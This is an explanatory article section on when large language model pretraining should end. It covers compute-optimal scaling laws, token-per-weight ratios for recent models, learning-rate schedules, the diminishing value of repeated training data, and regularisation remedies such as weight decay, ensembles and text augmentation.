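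The same reasoning applies to language models that must repeat their training text because new text is scarce. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) lists tuned dropout among the proposed remedies for the resulting overfitting. Other remedies mask the input instead of the hidden units. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds a second loss on randomly masked text, and *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) argues that the regularisation should depend on how predictable each token is.

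## Where does training end for large language models?

A large language model usually goes through most of its training text only once, so it has little chance to memorise that text. Training ends after a planned number of tokens, when the loss is normally still falling.

### One pass through the text

In a single pass, the network trains on each batch only once. The weights don't depend on a batch before its gradient is computed, so that gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the true risk, meaning that its average over all the batches the source could have produced equals the true gradient. SGD therefore takes noisy steps down the true risk. This no longer holds when a batch is repeated, because earlier steps have already fitted the weights to it.

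In the first section's one-weight model, repeated training on a single example pushed the weight past w = 2.20, where the true risk is lowest. If each step draws a new example, about one label in ten pulls the weight back, and the average update is zero at w = 2.20. The true risk is still above zero there because the label is partly random.

Text also has a floor above zero, since the next word is rarely certain. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion weights on 5 to 500 billion tokens. This formula fitted their final losses:

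L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Here N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is an estimate of the entropy of text, which is the loss of a perfect predictor. A predictor with that loss gives the correct next token a probability of about 0.18, as a geometric mean. The second term is the extra loss a network of size N would have even with perfect training, and the third is the extra loss from stopping after D tokens. Bottou and Bousquet split the error similarly, but Hoffmann and colleagues combine the estimation and optimisation errors in one term. They note that a single epoch never produces the minimiser of the training loss.

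The height of the floor is uncertain. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had guessed about 1.7 by extending their trends to the point where the trends contradict each other. The close agreement may be a coincidence, because the floor depends on the text and how it is split into tokens. Code, for example, is easier to predict than prose. Hoffmann and colleagues' largest model, Chinchilla, needed 0.34 bits per byte on GitHub code and 0.67 on web pages. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a run of 7.1 trillion tokens in which the loss fell steadily to about 1.7 by the end, so the floor for its text is probably lower.

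Even a much longer run probably couldn't fit all this text exactly. Storing text with an entropy of 1.69 nats per token takes 1.69/ln 2 ≈ 2.4 bits per token. At 20 tokens per weight, that is 49 bits per weight, but a 16-bit weight holds only 16. By this rough count, a network's lowest possible training loss is above zero if it has more than about 6.6 tokens of non-repeated training text per 16-bit weight, as for the networks in the fourth section that are too small for their data.

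### Splitting the budget between size and data

Training a network with N weights on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations. For each token, computing the prediction takes two operations per weight (a multiplication and an addition), and computing the gradient takes about four. Developers usually know their computing budget in advance, so they have to choose between a larger network and a longer run.

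Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best use of a fixed amount of compute is to train a very large network and stop well short of convergence. By their formulas, training should stop when the loss is about 10% above the value the network would reach with unlimited training. They estimated that researchers usually trained to within about 2% of that value. Compared with this usual practice, their recipe reaches the same loss with 2.7 times as many weights but about an eighth of the steps, which reduces compute by 65%. They recommended using most of any additional compute to enlarge the network. With ten times the compute, the network would be about 5.5 times as large and would train on 1.8 times as many tokens.

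Hoffmann and colleagues agreed with Kaplan and colleagues that training to convergence wastes compute, but found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, so ten times the compute means about 3.2 times as much of each. They attribute much of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model and took the loss for shorter runs from the middle of longer ones. The learning rate is still high at that point, so gradient noise keeps the loss above what a complete shorter run would reach.

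The fitted formula shows how Hoffmann and colleagues' result applied to Gopher, an earlier model also from DeepMind. Chinchilla used roughly the same compute as Gopher.

| Model | Weights | Tokens | Loss due to size | Loss due to data | Predicted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

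At the best split, 1% more tokens and 1% more weights would lower the loss equally. For Gopher, the extra tokens would have helped about four times as much as the extra weights, and for Chinchilla, 1.6 times as much. By the formula, the best model for this budget would be even smaller than Chinchilla, at 40 billion weights. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests, but its loss was still 0.16 above what it would reach with unlimited data. Halving that gap would take about twelve times as many tokens.

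These fits are imprecise. For a network of 67 billion weights, the recommended amount of training data is 1.7 trillion tokens by one of Hoffmann and colleagues' methods and 4.1 trillion by another. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) rebuilt part of their data and disputed the confidence intervals they reported for the formula.

### Training past the optimal split

People often reduce Hoffmann and colleagues' result to a rule of 20 training tokens per weight. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this rule minimises the loss only for a fixed training budget. A smaller model costs less to run for each token it produces, so developers often train a small model for much longer than the rule suggests.

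Many recent large models are mixtures of experts, which complicates the count. Each token passes through only a small share of the weights, and compute depends on these active weights. The table uses figures from the technical reports *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The DeepSeek report covers a large and a small model.

| Model | Tokens | Tokens per weight | Tokens per active weight |
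|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 300 billion | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 20 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 20 trillion | 36 | 364 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion | 21 | 673 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 32 trillion | 113 | 2,462 |

For the compute used to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the rule gives a dense network (one that uses all its weights for every token) with about 280 billion weights, trained on 5.7 trillion tokens. The real model has 1.6 trillion weights, of which 49 billion are active for each token. The comparison is rough because the rule came from dense networks, but the smaller number of active weights clearly favours less compute when the model is used over the lowest loss per unit of training compute.

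### The schedule sets the end point

Lowering the learning rate at the end of a run reduces the noise floor, so the planned length of the run affects its result. In Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments, a learning-rate schedule more than 25% longer than the run clearly raised the final loss, because training stopped before the rate had fallen far enough. For this reason, *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) uses a constant rate when it compares checkpoints from the same run.

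Many developers now hold the learning rate constant for most of the run and lower it only near the end. DeepSeek-V4 does this, lowering the rate to a tenth of its peak. This makes it easier to change when training ends, since developers can start the final decrease from any saved state.

NVIDIA shortened the pre-training of Nemotron 3 Ultra to 20 trillion tokens after the loss and the size of the gradient both began to climb at around 16 trillion. The team could not find the cause. They went back to a state saved at about 15 trillion tokens and immediately began lowering the learning rate, which had stopped the problem in test runs. They averaged saved weights over many different stretches of training, to imitate the effect of a lower learning rate, and used an average that balanced knowledge, mathematics and code rather than the last set of weights. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning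 then changed the weights further, with objectives other than the pre-training loss.

### What a repeated token is worth

Most big training runs already repeat some text. Chinchilla's training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times and its main web collection 1.24 times. *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026) describes a run of 23.5 trillion tokens that included two passes over a selected set of 1 trillion. Repetition is likely to become more common. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the compute used for pre-training grows fourfold each year, while the amount of web text grows by only 3%.

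In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured the effect of repeating training data on networks of 23 to 361 million weights. They trained the networks on web text for 1 to 16 epochs, with 5 to 300 training tokens per weight. They compared every repeated run with two runs without repetition, one that made a single pass over the same unique tokens and one that used the same compute by training on as many fresh tokens as the repeated run used in total.

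For each network size, they also measured how the loss falls with more fresh text. From this curve they read off U*, the number of fresh tokens that would give the same loss as the repeated run. If a run goes through U unique tokens several times, for a total of D, the average value of a repeated token is

η = (U* − U)/(D − U)

Suppose four epochs over 1 billion tokens give the same loss as 2.8 billion fresh tokens would. The 3 billion repeated tokens then lowered the loss as much as 1.8 billion additional fresh tokens would have, so η is 1.8/3 = 0.6.

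A token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens at every budget. Values above 1 are probably measurement noise. Later epochs were worth less, especially in runs with few tokens per weight. With eight epochs, the average value was zero or below at 5 tokens per weight, but about 0.65 at 300. A negative value means the run ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text.

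Chai and Xiong define the critical epoch count as the number of epochs at which η falls to one half. It hardly depends on the size of the network, and roughly follows

critical epochs ≈ 2.7·(D/N)^0.24

where D includes the repeats. For 20 training tokens per weight, the formula gives 5.5 epochs, and for 300 it gives 10.6. The direct measurements were slightly lower, at four to five epochs for budgets up to 20 and about ten for 300. In terms of unique text, the two cases have about 3.6 and 28 different tokens per weight.

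The best number of epochs depends on network size if the amount of text is fixed. With 1 billion unique tokens, a network of 127 million weights had its lowest loss on new text after about 15 epochs, and one of 2 billion weights after about 4. When the researchers instead gave each network 2.5 unique tokens per weight, the best number stayed near four at every size from 23 million to 1.2 billion weights. Earlier studies disagreed on whether larger networks tolerate less repetition, and Chai and Xiong attribute much of the disagreement to differences in what each study held fixed.

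The order of the repeats also matters. Training on each text file several times in a row, instead of going through the whole collection before repeating anything, raised the loss on new text by up to 0.46 bits per byte. It also almost removed the gap between the loss on new text and on text already seen, so a small gap between training and test loss does not prove that a model is good.

Chai and Xiong used neither weight decay nor dropout, so their figures may underestimate how much repetition a regularised network can tolerate. (Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, much like a penalty on the squared weights.)

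### Overfitting comes back

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured how weight decay changes the harm from repeating training data. They added a penalty to Hoffmann and colleagues' formula that grows with the number of extra epochs and with the ratio of weights to unique tokens. Raising the weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 cut the penalty's coefficient by about 70%.

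Their formula also gives larger networks and fewer epochs than the original formula, which treats repeated tokens as fresh. For 500 million unique tokens and the same compute, the original formula gave 700 million weights and ten epochs, and the trained network reached a perplexity of 20.4. The new formula gave 2.2 billion weights and three epochs, and the network reached 17.7. Chai and Xiong predict that the best runs increase size and epochs together until the loss stops improving at five or six epochs. But the run with 2.2 billion weights trained on 1.5 billion tokens, counting repeats. That is less than one token per weight, far outside their grid, and they accept that larger networks with fewer epochs may do better there.

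Kim and colleagues fixed the text at 200 million tokens and ignored the cost of compute. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, a network of 300 million weights overfitted after too many epochs. Making the network larger didn't solve this. Even with the number of epochs tuned for each size, a network of 1.4 billion weights did worse than one of 600 million.

They then tuned the weight decay together with the learning rate and the number of epochs. The best weight decay was 0.8 for a network with 150 million weights and 3.2 for the two largest networks, about 30 times the usual value. With these settings, each increase in size lowered the loss. Extrapolating to infinitely many weights gave a loss of 3.43, compared with 3.75 for the best network trained the usual way.

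Kim and colleagues trained several networks of 300 million weights separately and averaged their output scores. An ensemble of three had a lower loss than the 3.43 predicted for a single network of unlimited size. Most of the benefit remained when the networks differed only in their starting weights or only in the order of the data, so either difference alone makes their errors different enough for averaging to help. The networks that worked best in ensembles were trained for more epochs and with less weight decay than the best single network, and were individually more overfitted.

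Kim and colleagues estimate that an ensemble's loss would approach 3.17 if both the number and the size of its networks grew without limit. They calculate that the usual method would need 5.17 times as much text to match that loss. It would need 3.75 times as much to match an ensemble they actually trained, which had five networks with 1.4 billion weights each. To avoid running many networks, they also trained one small network on a mix of the original text and text generated by an ensemble of eight. This network had a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best ordinary network of the same size.

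### Changing the text on each pass

Another remedy is to alter the text slightly each time the network sees it. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* tested this on a network of 150 million weights with only 75 million tokens. Without alterations, the loss on new text was lowest at epoch 16 and rose for the rest of the 100-epoch run. The table shows the lowest loss for several kinds of alteration.

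| Change to the training text | Lowest loss | Epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.015 | 16 |
| 15% of input tokens hidden | 3.910 | 28 |
| 15% of input tokens replaced at random | 3.841 | 28 |
| Half of the passages reversed | 3.910 | 32 |
| Predict a token up to five places ahead, usually the next | 3.870 | 60 |
| Middle of half the passages moved to the end | 3.947 | 16 |

The network always had to predict the original tokens, even where the input contained wrong ones. Combining a low rate of random replacement with reversal and prediction further ahead lowered the loss to 3.805. The last change in the table, training a model to fill gaps, didn't delay overfitting, and by epoch 40 the loss was higher than with unchanged text. The study attributes this to the rearranged text being too different from the normal text used to test the network.

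These gains are partly due to a weakly regularised baseline. The study used a weight decay of 0.033, about a twenty-fourth of the best value that Kim and colleagues found for a network of the same size trained on more text. Stronger weight decay alone might have closed some of the gap, but the study didn't test how much.

Later training on specialised text has the same limit. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* continued training an existing model of 600 million weights on 100 million tokens of mathematics, mixed with general text. Accuracy on mathematics problems rose until about 50 epochs and then dropped sharply. The loss on the most predictable half of the tokens stayed near zero, while the loss on the least predictable quarter fell and then rose. The paper's method therefore hides only predictable tokens from the input, and hides more of them as training continues. It outperformed ordinary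 dropout and weight decay on models of up to 8 billion weights. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that repeating data can also work better than adding fresh text when fine-tuning on long worked solutions with the same compute.

### Which limit applies

The number of unique tokens per weight and the number of epochs largely determine what limits a language model's performance. The boundaries in the table are approximate and come mostly from networks far smaller than today's largest.

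| Training text | Main limit | Regularisers |
|---|---|---|
| One pass, 20 or more tokens per weight | Compute | Little need; dropout usually hurts |
| Two to four passes, several unique tokens per weight | Mostly compute | Small gains at most |
| Many passes, or fewer unique tokens than weights | Text | Strong weight decay, altered text and ensembles all help |

Developers still use a weight decay of 0.1 in single-pass runs, including those for DeepSeek-V4 and Instella-MoE, though probably not mainly to prevent overfitting. In networks with normalisation layers, weight decay also changes the effective size of each step, so it can help optimisation even when there is no overfitting to prevent.

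When a model trains on its data in a single pass, the loss on each new batch is also a test loss, and Hoffmann and colleagues used it that way. Once text repeats, this is no longer true. Developers then need separate validation text to tell whether another epoch would help, and early stopping becomes useful again.
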